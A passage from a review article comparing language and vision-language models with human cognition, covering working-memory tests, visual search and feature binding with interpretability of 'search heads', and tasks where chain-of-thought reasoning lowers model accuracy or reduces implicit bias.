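The models' results resembled people's only on n-back. A model that can repeat 50 digits has room for three letters, so it must fail at 3-back for some other reason. In people, working memory is also linked to other abilities, such as adapting when the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. The models did worse than people on that task, and their memory scores didn't predict their performance.

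*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* describes the same contrast in 15 frontier models, which repeated digits in order almost perfectly but whose accuracy fell sharply when they had to reverse them. People's span drops only from about seven digits to five. One would expect a much larger gap in models, because induction heads help a model continue a list in order but not reverse it.

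Backward span correlated with scores on two reasoning tests, and Xiong and colleagues found a similar link between working memory and general benchmarks. Such links, which psychologists value in people, are weaker evidence in language models because a larger or better-trained model tends to improve at almost everything.

### Newer models and written steps

Newer models no longer show the limit of about three. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. Without special instructions, the models were nearly perfect on all ten, including n-back up to $n=3$. They repeated lists of 20 digits, while people managed 6.88 on average. They also reversed digits well, so the collapse in the other study must depend on the models, the length of the lists or other details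 of the test.

Asking the models to imitate a person with limited memory helped little on most tasks. Their scores came closer to people's when the researchers gave them only four slots for notes and made them answer from the notes alone, but their errors still differed from people's. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, and the models with four slots did so 94% of the time. These models often left off the end of the list.

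Some recent models still fail when they have to combine many updates without writing out their steps. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models problems in which several people gain, lose or exchange points, and asked for one person's final score. With three to seven updates, accuracy was 31.7% when the models had room only for a short answer and 88.0% when they could write out their steps. GPT-5.2 got 56 of 60 right even without steps, but no model exceeded 10% once there were 50 or more updates.

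Some of these failures were due only to format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 140 on the longer problems because it hit the length limit every time, but it solved all 60 of the shorter ones with written steps.

The other failures don't show a lack of storage, because every update stayed in the prompt. The model had to pick out the relevant changes and add them up before producing its first token. Accuracy was 85% on separate problems with a single update, but 52% when one relevant update appeared among others. It fell to 18% with four or more relevant updates. So the model seems to have difficulty with both selecting and adding. Giving a model only the relevant changes, as a plain sum such as 15 + 2 − 2 − 3, would show how much of the failure is arithmetic.

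## Visual search: attention, binding and a remedy drawn from psychology

In a visual search task, people look for a target, such as a green L, among other objects. Psychologists use these tasks to find out what people can see at a glance and what takes attention. Researchers have given similar tasks to vision-language models, language models that also accept images. As with the n-back task, the leading explanation of the models' errors is interference between similar items, here objects that share a colour or a shape. This explanation also led to a prediction about which kind of training would remove the errors.

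### Two meanings of attention

People can't analyse everything in view in detail, so they select part of the scene to process further. Psychologists call this selective attention. What people select depends partly on salience, meaning how much an item stands out from its neighbours, and partly on what they are trying to do.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and uses self-attention, a form of weighted averaging, to mix information between patches. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention groups similar patches. The weight between two patches depends on the dot product of a query and a key, which they interpret as a measure of similarity. Each patch would then take most of its information from patches that resemble it and become even more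 like them. Mehrani and Tsotsos also point out that vision transformers process an image in a single pass from input to output, so a goal cannot influence what the network selects.

They tested several vision transformers that classify images. In one experiment, each image contained rows of figures that alternated between two kinds, such as red and blue. For each component of a self-attention step's output, they calculated a grouping index

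$$\text{GI}=\frac{|A_1-A_2|}{A_1+A_2}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs at the two kinds of figure. In a standard vision transformer, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer. This is weak evidence of grouping. The index can't be negative, and it would also be above zero if a component simply encoded colour and the patches exchanged no information at all.

Mehrani and Tsotsos's second, more informative experiment used 2,514 images, each showing 49 items, one of which differed from the rest in colour, orientation or size. People notice such an item almost immediately. If self-attention picked out salient items, its output should be strongest at the odd one. But in most of the networks, checking locations in order of output strength found the odd item no faster than chance. However, they averaged the output over all its components, which could hide a signal that only a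 few of them carry.

The argument about similarity has a gap. The network computes queries and keys with two different learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. For patches with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the dot product is

$$q_i\cdot k_j=x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j$$

Depending on the query and key matrices, a patch can give a large weight to another patch that looks nothing like it. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) analysed the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and found that early layers of many vision transformers attend more to similar patches, while late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones, such as other parts of the same object or the background. "Grouping" therefore describes the early layers better than the late ones.

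The argument about goals applies to image classifiers, which receive no instructions. A vision-language model processes an image together with a question, so the attention weights from the question's words to the image patches can depend on what the user wants to find. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared people's priority maps, which show the parts of an image that matter most for a goal, with those of Qwen and Gemma models. The maps were more alike when the person and the model had the same goal. However, the images contained the target, and both people and models tend to attend directly to a visible target, so the match may only show that the models can locate objects. Images without the target are a stricter test, because a model then has to predict where such an object would usually be.

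A match with human gaze can also have a trivial cause. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a map favouring the centre of every image predicted gaze well. The four models the researchers trained still matched human gaze after this was taken into account, but less closely than the raw scores suggested.

### Why some targets pop out

In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed feature integration theory, according to which people register simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole visual field at once, but can combine an object's features only by attending to it. This division resembles the one between automatic and controlled processing.

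The theory explains why a green circle among red circles "pops out". People find it about equally fast however many red circles there are, because green occurs in only one place. A green L among red Ls and green Ts doesn't pop out, because it shares its shape with the red Ls and its colour with the green Ts. Psychologists call this a conjunction search. It takes longer with each added object, and they measure the increase as a slope, in milliseconds per item.

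Suppose a person checks $N$ items one at a time, spends $t$ milliseconds on each, and stops on finding the target. The average search times are

$$T_{\text{present}}=\frac{N+1}{2}\,t,\qquad T_{\text{absent}}=N\,t$$

so the slope should be twice as steep when the target is absent. In a large data set that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2010, the slopes for conjunction search were 9.2 milliseconds per item with a target and 25.7 without one, a ratio of 2.8. The order is right, but people evidently don't follow this exact procedure. Wolfe's own theory, Guided Search, holds that people use features such as colour to direct attention to likely targets, and give up when they are confident enough that there isn't one. A rising slope doesn't prove that people check items one at a time either, because a parallel process with limited capacity also slows down as items are added.

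When people have to answer too quickly to attend to each object, they sometimes see illusory conjunctions. For example, they might report a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle. The binding problem is the difficulty of tracking which features belong to which object.

It arises for any system that represents objects by reusing the same features. In the simplest case, each object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and the scene is the sum of its objects. Two different scenes then have the same representation:

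$$(\text{green}+\text{L})+(\text{red}+\text{T})=(\text{green}+\text{T})+(\text{red}+\text{L})$$

Processing one object at a time avoids the confusion. So does a conjunctive code, which has a separate representation for every combination of features. For six colours and six shapes, this takes 36 representations instead of 12, and what the system learns about red squares does not carry over to red circles. A compositional code, which reuses features, generalises better but causes interference when several objects share them.

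### Testing the theory on vision-language models

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that the binding problem explains why these models could describe complex photographs but failed at simple tasks such as counting. They showed GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 images with 4 to 50 distractors. Half of the images also contained a target. When the target had a unique colour, all four models were perfectly accurate regardless of the number of distractors. In conjunction search, they were about 90% accurate with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

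The theory had predicted this contrast, and a general difficulty with crowded images would not produce it. Campbell and colleagues then separated the effect of interference from that of the number of objects more directly. They asked models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects and counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that confuses their features might report a yellow X. Models made more errors in describing scenes with more triplets.

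Scenes with many triplets also contain fewer different colours and shapes, which could cause other kinds of confusion. Campbell and colleagues measured how far each description was from the correct one. A stricter test would check whether the nonexistent objects in the models' descriptions are the particular recombinations that the triplets make possible.

Their counting experiment fits the theory less well. Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six, which is close to the four to six objects that people can count at a glance. Models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to greater overlap between the representations of similar objects. However, the prompt required the models to describe every object before giving a total, so they were not counting at a glance. A list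 of distinct descriptions may also be easier to keep track of than the same description repeated fifteen times.

In an independent test, *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models and 90 people which quarter of an image contained the target. When the target digit had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. Its accuracy fell as distractors were added when it had to tell a 2 from 5s of the same colour, or find a digit by a combination of colour and shape. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got slightly worse with more distractors even when colour identified the target, and Llama 3.2 90B did poorly on most tasks, so pop-out isn't common to all such models.

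Burden and colleagues also looked for the stage at which Llama 90B solves each task. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors and found that information about a target with a unique colour was available in earlier layers than information about a target defined by a conjunction of features. This resembles human vision, in which early visual areas handle simple salience and higher areas take part in conjunction search.

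### Newer models and their reasoning tokens

*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. The models searched for a red T either among black Ts, where it should pop out, or among red Ls and black Ts. A model's single answer has no useful reaction time, so Wick measured effort by counting the tokens in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before answering.

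Every model was perfect when the target had a unique colour. The table shows the results for conjunction search.

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters | Extra tokens per letter, target present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | no reasoning |
| o4-mini | 54% | not reliably above zero |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 90% | no reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 0.90 |
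| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 4.98 |

The failure that Campbell and colleagues found had therefore almost disappeared from frontier models by mid-2026, at least for displays of this size. But some models still differed in how many tokens they used for the two kinds of search. GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each additional letter in conjunction search, while no model used more than half an extra token per letter when the target had a unique colour. The unique-colour displays were just as crowded, so the number of letters alone can't explain the increase. GPT-5.5 also used at least as many tokens for sharp images as for slightly blurred ones, so difficulty making out small letters wasn't the main cause.

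Claude Opus 4.8 is harder for the theory to explain. The model can adjust how much it reasons, and it typically used about five tokens, too few to go through 32 letters in writing. It still found nearly every target. It may have learned separate representations for some combinations, or its layers may carry out several steps of search that never appear in the text. Wick could not examine the model's internals to find out.

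Wick reports that models show a steeper slope when the target is present than when it is absent, the reverse of the human pattern, but the results for GPT-5.5 depend on the task.

| Search | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction | 9.2 ms per item | 25.7 ms per item |
| GPT-5.5, conjunction | 4.98 tokens per item | 2.94 tokens per item |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens per item | 12.5 tokens per item |

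Wick suggests that in conjunction search the models may use tokens to confirm a target and stop early when they answer "no". But the same behaviour should have produced the same order when all the letters were black, and there GPT-5.5 showed the human order, with a ratio of about 3.3. The prediction therefore failed for only one kind of search, and nobody has explained why the two kinds differ.

Another prediction failed more clearly. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones but have trouble finding a vertical bar among tilted ones, so confirming that a set of vertical bars contains no tilted one should be easy. This was the hardest case for both frontier models. GPT-5.5 answered correctly but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 for the opposite task. Claude Opus 4.8 was right only 51 times out of 100 because it often reported a tilted bar that wasn't there. The two tasks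 used different questions ("Is there a tilted bar?" and "Is there a vertical bar?"), so the wording may have contributed to the difference.

### People and models on the same images

A model might make human-like errors because it processes images as people do, or because some images are hard for people and models alike. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (*Human-Like Attention?*, 2026) gave the same images to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models. The target was a plain yellow square or cube among 3 to 255 other objects, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

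The researchers compared error rates across 18 combinations of search type and 2D or 3D display. People's error rates correlated with the models' at 0.82, and their response times correlated with the models' error rates at 0.91. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the match may reflect the objective difficulty of the searches. For any observer, telling a yellow square from yellow circles requires finer information than telling it from blue squares. The searches also ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, so even two very different systems could rank them similarly.

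Cases where people and models disagree are therefore more useful. In one condition, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. In another, a third of them were blue circles. The models made more errors on this more varied mixture, but people found it easier. With 128 objects, including the target, the first display contains 65 yellow objects and the second only 43, so a person who ignores everything blue has a third fewer to check. Guided Search predicts this benefit.

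People and models also differed when there was no target. People took longer but made fewer errors than when the target was present. With the first mixture and 256 objects, the models missed at most 9% of targets but reported a target in more than half of the images that had none. With a harder 3D mixture that also varied surface texture, they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there.

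These opposite biases may hide similar abilities. The measure $d'$ from the n-back studies separates how well an observer can tell two cases apart from a general tendency to say "yes". A hit rate of 91% with 50% false alarms gives a $d'$ of about 1.3, and a hit rate of 21% with 1% false alarms gives about 1.5. These values are rough because the published rates are averages over three models, but they suggest that the extreme errors come partly from the models' threshold for answering "present".

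### Overlapping features and search heads

The behavioural studies support interference as a hypothesis. Ananthaswamy's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* describes the work of Campbell and colleagues and notes that such a hypothesis does not identify the components responsible. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for those components in models whose internals they could inspect.

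They first asked whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses a compositional code. They showed it single letters in every combination of four colours and four shapes, and measured how similar its internal vectors were. In a compositional code, the vector for a red L should be somewhat similar to those for a red T and a green L, and least similar to that for a green T. In a conjunctive code, it should be similar only to the vector for another red L. The observed similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

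The second figure is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code. If objects that share one feature have a similarity of 0.5, even a perfectly compositional code would correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, because both patterns include each object's perfect similarity to itself. Two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, also matched the compositional pattern better than the conjunctive one, though less closely.

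Haputhanthri and colleagues next gave Qwen images with one target and 49 distractors, about a third of which shared no feature with the target. The model attended mostly to distractors with the target's colour or shape. They conclude that interference from these distractors causes binding errors. The evidence is not yet sufficient, because a good searcher would also start with objects that have one of the right features. One could check whether attention to these distractors is stronger when the model gets the answer wrong, as the interference explanation implies.

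They found the clearest mechanism in Molmo-7B, a model that can "point" at objects. When asked how many people are in a photograph, Molmo writes the coordinates of each person in turn before giving a total. While it wrote each pair of coordinates, its internal attention concentrated on that object, and the match was closest in layer 19. Its developers had trained it to write these coordinates, but not to direct its attention anywhere in particular.

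To find out whether this attention determines the coordinates, the researchers swapped attention maps, the sets of weights over the parts of the image. They took the map from the moment when the model pointed at object B and inserted it when the model was about to point at object A. If $f$ is the model's output score (before the softmax) for a set of coordinates, the effect of the swap is

$$s=\big[f_{\text{normal}}(A)-f_{\text{normal}}(B)\big]+\big[f_{\text{swapped}}(B)-f_{\text{swapped}}(A)\big]$$

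If the model normally prefers A's coordinates by 4 points and prefers B's by 3 after the swap, the effect is 7. If the swap changes nothing, the preference for B is still −4 and the effect is zero. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19, where a small set of attention heads had significant effects. Haputhanthri and colleagues call them search heads.

The swaps also showed how Molmo tracks its progress as it goes through objects in a fixed order. When the researchers inserted attention from a later object, Molmo continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they inserted attention from an earlier object, it continued with the objects it had not yet counted instead of starting again from the earlier one. So the model must have a record of its progress separate from its current attention. A simple description such as "attends to one object at a time" would not have revealed this.

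This mechanism would have been hard to find from Molmo's attention maps alone, because they mix search with other processing. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Molmo's attention maps resembled maps of an image's edges more than any other model's did. Swapping maps, by contrast, shows which heads matter for the answer.

Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. When Haputhanthri and colleagues stopped the most important ones from attending to the image, accuracy over 100 examples dropped substantially, even when they ablated only a few heads. Ablating random heads or the least important ones reduced accuracy only slightly.

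### Teaching a model to search one object at a time

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues reasoned that if training on multi-object tasks removed a model's binding errors, it would do so by replacing the compositional code with a conjunctive one, and the model would generalise less well. Processing objects one at a time should avoid the errors and keep the benefits of the compositional code. In 2026, Haputhanthri and colleagues tested a version of this prediction by training one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to answer immediately and another to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering.

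For the search task, both versions trained on 2,000 scenes of 50 objects with at most one target. They then had to find colour and shape combinations that had never been targets in training. Both were nearly perfect when the scene had one target, but only the pointing version still did well when there were more, even though extra targets should make the task easier.

| Task | Training | Harder test | Immediate answer | Pointing first |
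|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | At most 1 target among 50 objects | 2 to 50 targets | Did not generalise | Generalised |
| Counting shapes | Up to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Fell to 0% | Generalised well |
| Counting in photographs | Up to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Weaker | Stronger, but both struggled even with familiar numbers |

The immediate-answer version must have learned something other than how to look for a target, perhaps how to detect a combination that occurs exactly once. This shortcut would also work for new combinations but would fail if there were two targets. After pointing training, the model attended much more to the target and less to the distractors, as the theory implies.

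The counting results are less specific evidence about binding. No correct answer in training exceeded ten, so the immediate-answer version may never have learned to output "eleven". The pointing version numbered its coordinates, starting with $x_1$ and $y_1$, so it could take the total from the last number.

Haputhanthri and colleagues ran several controls that partly address this. In one, the model wrote the same numbered list of shapes and colours but with dots in place of coordinates. In another, it gave each description before the coordinates, and in a third it wrote only dots before its answer. The model did best when it gave the coordinates immediately before each description, so numbering the objects and writing more text don't fully explain the benefit. A longer prompt also didn't fix the version in which the model answered immediately. These controls are the best evidence that the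 model has to select a location first and then read off the features there, as people do according to feature integration theory.

The theory's warning about ordinary training was only partly correct. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o to name the quarter of the image containing the odd digit, without pointing. Training on 100 or 1,000 examples with up to 49 distractors substantially improved its accuracy, even on images with 50 to 99 distractors. The model also got better at finding a T among Ls, but not at finding targets defined by both colour and shape. Training without pointing can therefore generalise to some new tasks, but perhaps not to those that require a new kind of binding. Testing the theory's explanation for the failure would require comparing a model's code before and after such training to see whether it had become more conjunctive.

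A simpler remedy needs no training at all. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each image and told the model to scan it in order. They scored search by the harmonic mean of accuracy with a target ($V$) and without one ($I$):

$$\text{score}=\frac{2VI}{V+I}$$

A model that always answers "no" gets 0 on this measure. Average scores for 2D images with 20 to 50 objects rose from 0.48 to 0.73 in GPT-4o and from 0.34 to 0.66 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's counting accuracy on 2D images rose from 12% to 39%. The gains were smaller on natural images, where GPT-4o improved from 30% to 36% and Qwen2.5-VL got slightly worse.

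Izadi and colleagues found that telling a model to scan in order was not enough without the lines. This agrees with the controls for pointing, where descriptions alone helped less than descriptions tied to locations. But Izadi and colleagues did not examine whether the lines make a model's attention move from one strip to the next. The lines might also help by giving the model landmarks for describing positions.

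### How the theory connects behaviour, mechanism and remedy

Molmo's developers had already taught their model to point, which improved its performance on several tasks, so the procedure did not come from psychology. Haputhanthri and colleagues say they aimed to explain why such procedures work. The theory contributed the idea that pointing helps because it separates objects that share features. It also predicted that a model trained this way would generalise where one trained to answer immediately would not. A list of the search heads alone would not have implied this difference in advance.

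The failed predictions concern the order of the two slopes in conjunction search, the benefit of ignoring blue objects, and the tilted bars. Most depend on people's strategies for deciding where to look and when to stop, and the rest on how the human visual system represents orientation. A model could share neither the strategies nor the representation and still have a binding problem, because that problem comes from reusing features for several objects. It should therefore affect any system with a compositional code and no way to separate the objects.

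The connection between the search heads and binding still lacks one test. Ablating the heads lowers accuracy, but this could happen if they supplied visual information of any kind. If they solve the binding problem, ablating them should impair conjunction search but leave the model able to find a target with a unique colour. The model should also make errors that combine the colour of one object in the image with the shape of another.

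## Overthinking: predicting where written reasoning makes models worse

In the search and counting tasks, models did better when they wrote down each object before answering. Chain of thought like this also helps with many other tasks, especially in mathematics and logic. But on some tasks it makes models worse, which researchers call overthinking. People also do some tasks worse when they think in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used those tasks to predict where chain of thought would hurt models.

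### When putting things into words hurts people

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others did something unrelated. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight faces that fitted similar descriptions. Those who had written a description were right 38% of the time, while the others were right 64% of the time.

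Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) mentions the same effect for colours. According to Liu and colleagues, people recognise a face mainly by how its features are arranged, but tend to describe the features one by one. The effect doesn't occur with things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

Artificial grammar learning is another example. The grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with a letter, and every path from start to finish spells a permitted string. After studying some of these strings, people can tell new permitted strings from others, but they can't explain how. In a 1993 experiment, people who put their knowledge into words did worse. Some studies, but not all, have also found that people do worse when told to look for rules.

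### Six tasks from the human literature

Liu and colleagues sorted such findings into six types and adapted one experiment from each. They expected chain of thought to make a model worse at a task if thinking makes people worse at it for a reason that also applies to models.

| Task | Why thinking hurts people | Effect of chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | The patterns are hard to put into words | Accuracy fell in 7 of 8 models |
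| Matching faces | Words describe faces poorly | Accuracy fell in all 6 models |
| Learning labels with exceptions | Explaining favours general rules | Models needed 2.3 to 4.3 times as many attempts |
| Spotting contradictions | People talk themselves into accepting them | From +43 to −8 points |
| Judging the tilt of water glasses | Imagining the movement works better | From +2 to −8 points, none significant |
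| Choosing the best of four apartments | There is too much to remember | From +15 to −2 points in 3 of 4 models |

For the grammar task, they generated 100 grammars. The model read 15 permitted strings and judged whether a new one followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the other half had one wrong letter. For the face task, they generated images of 2,500 people. The model saw one face and had to find the same person among five images, all of which matched the same description of age, hair, eyes and so on. The table shows accuracy when models answered directly and when they reasoned first. Guessing would give 50% on grammars and 20% on faces.

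| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | not tested | not tested |
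| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | not tested | not tested |
| InternVL2 76B | not tested | not tested | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | not tested | not tested | 9.2% | 6.0% |

The largest loss that Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 points. On 440 of the grammar problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. These are different models, so reasoning might not be the only cause. But GPT-4o also fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned, on a subset of the same size, so a loss nearly as large occurs within one model.

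In the task with exceptions, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes. They made up to 15 passes through the list and got feedback after every answer. A description such as "drives on glaciers" indicated the right class for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle had a different licence plate, so a model that remembered the plates could get all ten right. With chain of thought, the average number of passes rose from 2.9 to 12.5 in GPT-4o, from 2.3 to 6.4 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 2.4 to 5.5 in Claude 3 Opus.

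### Do the losses have the same cause as in people?

These predictions were novel, and their direction was right in almost every comparison. But Liu and colleagues also ran additional tests to show that the losses were robust, and those tests give grounds to doubt that models lose accuracy for the same reasons as people.

If words hurt face matching because they can't distinguish similar faces, the loss should shrink when the faces have different descriptions. Liu and colleagues tried 100 sets of such faces. GPT-4o scored 61% directly and 32% with reasoning, a loss of 29 points, compared with 13 when the descriptions were identical. They count this as further support because reasoning hurt again, but verbal overshadowing predicts a smaller loss. The task also differs from the human one because the model can still attend to the original image while it reasons, whereas the witnesses had to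 rely on memory.

The vehicle results initially fit the human explanation better. GPT-4o with reasoning levelled off at getting about eight out of ten vehicles right, the score it would get by following the general rule and missing the exceptions. It also did better than direct answering on the first pass, when a model can rely only on a general rule. These two results are more specific evidence than slower learning.

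Liu and colleagues then replaced the licence plates with a 0 for one class and a 1 for the other, which gave the list the simplest possible general rule, with no exceptions. Explaining helps people discover broad, simple patterns, so reasoning should have helped here. But GPT-4o with reasoning failed to learn the list within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials, while GPT-4o answering directly learned it in 1.84 passes on average. So the model doesn't seem to favour general rules as such. It may favour features with an obvious meaning, which are easier to write a plausible argument about.

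The loss also disappeared when GPT-4o was prompted to focus on the original licence plates and check whether it had seen each one before. Both versions then got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials. Chain of thought therefore left the model able to use the plates, but led it to choose a poor strategy.

Liu and colleagues give a grammar example in which GPT-4o rejected the string DGBDQC. It wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, although nine of the 15 had five or six. The pattern here is easy to put into words, because each pair of neighbouring letters (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occurs in the examples. When the prompt recommended looking for such pairs, accuracy with reasoning rose only to 68.4%. At least some of the loss may therefore come from careless reasoning rather than from patterns that language can't express.

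### The tasks without a consistent loss

Liu and colleagues attribute the other three results to differences between people and models. Models have read a lot about formal logic, which most participants in the human experiment had not studied. They have never tilted a glass, so reasoning does not displace a better method. They can look back at every fact about the apartments, whereas people saw each fact only briefly.

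It's not clear how much of this they worked out in advance. In their review of the human findings, they say they anticipated less harm from chain of thought on these tasks, but in their introduction they offer the same reasons as possible explanations for the results. They don't mention registering any predictions, and they acknowledge trying many variations of these three tasks. A different version might still have produced a loss.

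Only one of their reasons can have come from the data. On the contradiction task, most models were close to chance without reasoning, which left little room to get worse. With reasoning, GPT-4o, for instance, rose from about 51% to 94% on one set of sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate model without reasoning, and lost about five points on each of the two large sets. Claude 3 Opus lost four points on one and eight on the other. If knowledge of logic protects models from the human error, these two models should not have got worse.

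The other two explanations are plausible but weakly tested. The glasses task had only 100 problems, so even the largest change, from 39% to 31%, could easily be chance. In the apartment task, reasoning mostly helped the two Claude models, made little difference to GPT-4o except on the easiest choices, and often left Llama 3.1 70B unable to give an answer. One could test the memory explanation by removing each fact from the prompt after the model has read it, as in the experiments where models had only four slots for notes. If the explanation is right, reasoning should then do more harm.

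The selection method as a whole has some support. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier survey that also tested chain of thought against direct answering. Their own set included significantly more losses from chain of thought, and the losses were larger. However, the 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are far from independent. Psychology may be useful for predicting where losses occur even if its explanations of them are wrong.

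### From implicit learning to implicit bias

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) derived a further prediction from the grammar result. Implicit bias means associations, such as between men and careers, that show up in indirect tests even when people don't endorse them. One theory is that people learn these associations by picking up which things occur together, much as they learn an artificial grammar. If reasoning disrupts what a model has learned in this way, it should also reduce the model's implicit bias.

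In their test, a model labels each word in a list of career and family words with a man's or a woman's name. The bias score is

$$\text{bias}=p(\text{man's name}\mid\text{career})+p(\text{woman's name}\mid\text{family})-1$$

where each $p$ is the proportion of words that got that name. A score of 1 means that every answer followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias. Apsel and Jones tested fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, 50 times each.

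| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Bias fell by about 69% in the OpenAI and Claude models, and by up to 91% in some settings. The changes in Gemini and Llama were not significant. The OpenAI comparison again involves two different models, while the Claude and Gemini comparisons switch reasoning on or off in the same model.

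Apsel and Jones then tested their theory against an alternative, that reasoning disrupts learned associations in general. Some neutral words tend to appear with positive or negative ones. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage", while "restore" often comes before words like "peace". Models had these associations too, and if the alternative were right, reasoning should have weakened them. It did not weaken them in any model, and the scores of the OpenAI and Claude models rose slightly.

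So the theory led to a correct prediction about two model families, but apparently for the wrong reason. Apsel and Jones now suggest that reasoning lets models apply values they learned in further training, and that these values would concern stereotypes but not words like "cause". This would explain both results, and differences in training might explain why Gemini and Llama didn't change. But Apsel and Jones proposed this explanation after the fact, and they recommend testing it by varying that training in a single model.

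### How models read "some" and "or"

Someone who hears "some students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. "Or" similarly suggests "not both". Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Entertain, then Cancel* whether reasoning makes models more or less likely to draw such conclusions.

Two theories of how people draw the conclusion imply different effects of more thinking. On the effort account, drawing it takes mental effort, so more thinking should make it more common. On the default-and-cancel account, the conclusion arises automatically, and a listener gives it up if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it, so more thinking could make it less common. The readings with and without the conclusion are both legitimate, so a shift between them isn't necessarily a loss of accuracy.

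Before the main experiments, Kou and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and results that would refute them. For example, they would reject both accounts if reasoning changed the readings by less than three points in models of every size. They then gave each model the same sentences with reasoning off and on, or at low and high effort.

| Prediction | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking makes "not all" and "not both" more common (effort) | Less common for at least one of the two words in 30 of 40 open models | Failed |
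| Thinking makes them less common (default and cancel) | Held for "some" and "or", but a score that included other words hardly changed in one of the three main models | Partly held |
| Thinking makes small models more literal and large ones less so | The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 became much more literal | Failed |
| Thinking improves conclusions that depend on context, such as indirect answers | Improved on several sets of questions | Held |
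| Thinking doesn't increase sensitivity to how much the speaker knows (default and cancel) | Sensitivity decreased in one model and was near zero in the others | Held in one model |
| Extra unrelated text makes answers more literal, like a memory load in people | More literal in one model, less in another | Failed |
| The literal reading appears during training on answers that a program can check | Appeared earlier in two model families | Mixed |
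| A sentence about the speaker's intention restores at least half the lost readings | Restored less than half in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 | Partly held |
| Words like "technically" come just before the change | True of 21% of the reasoning texts that changed | Failed |

They didn't test two further predictions, including one that models would follow human differences between words.

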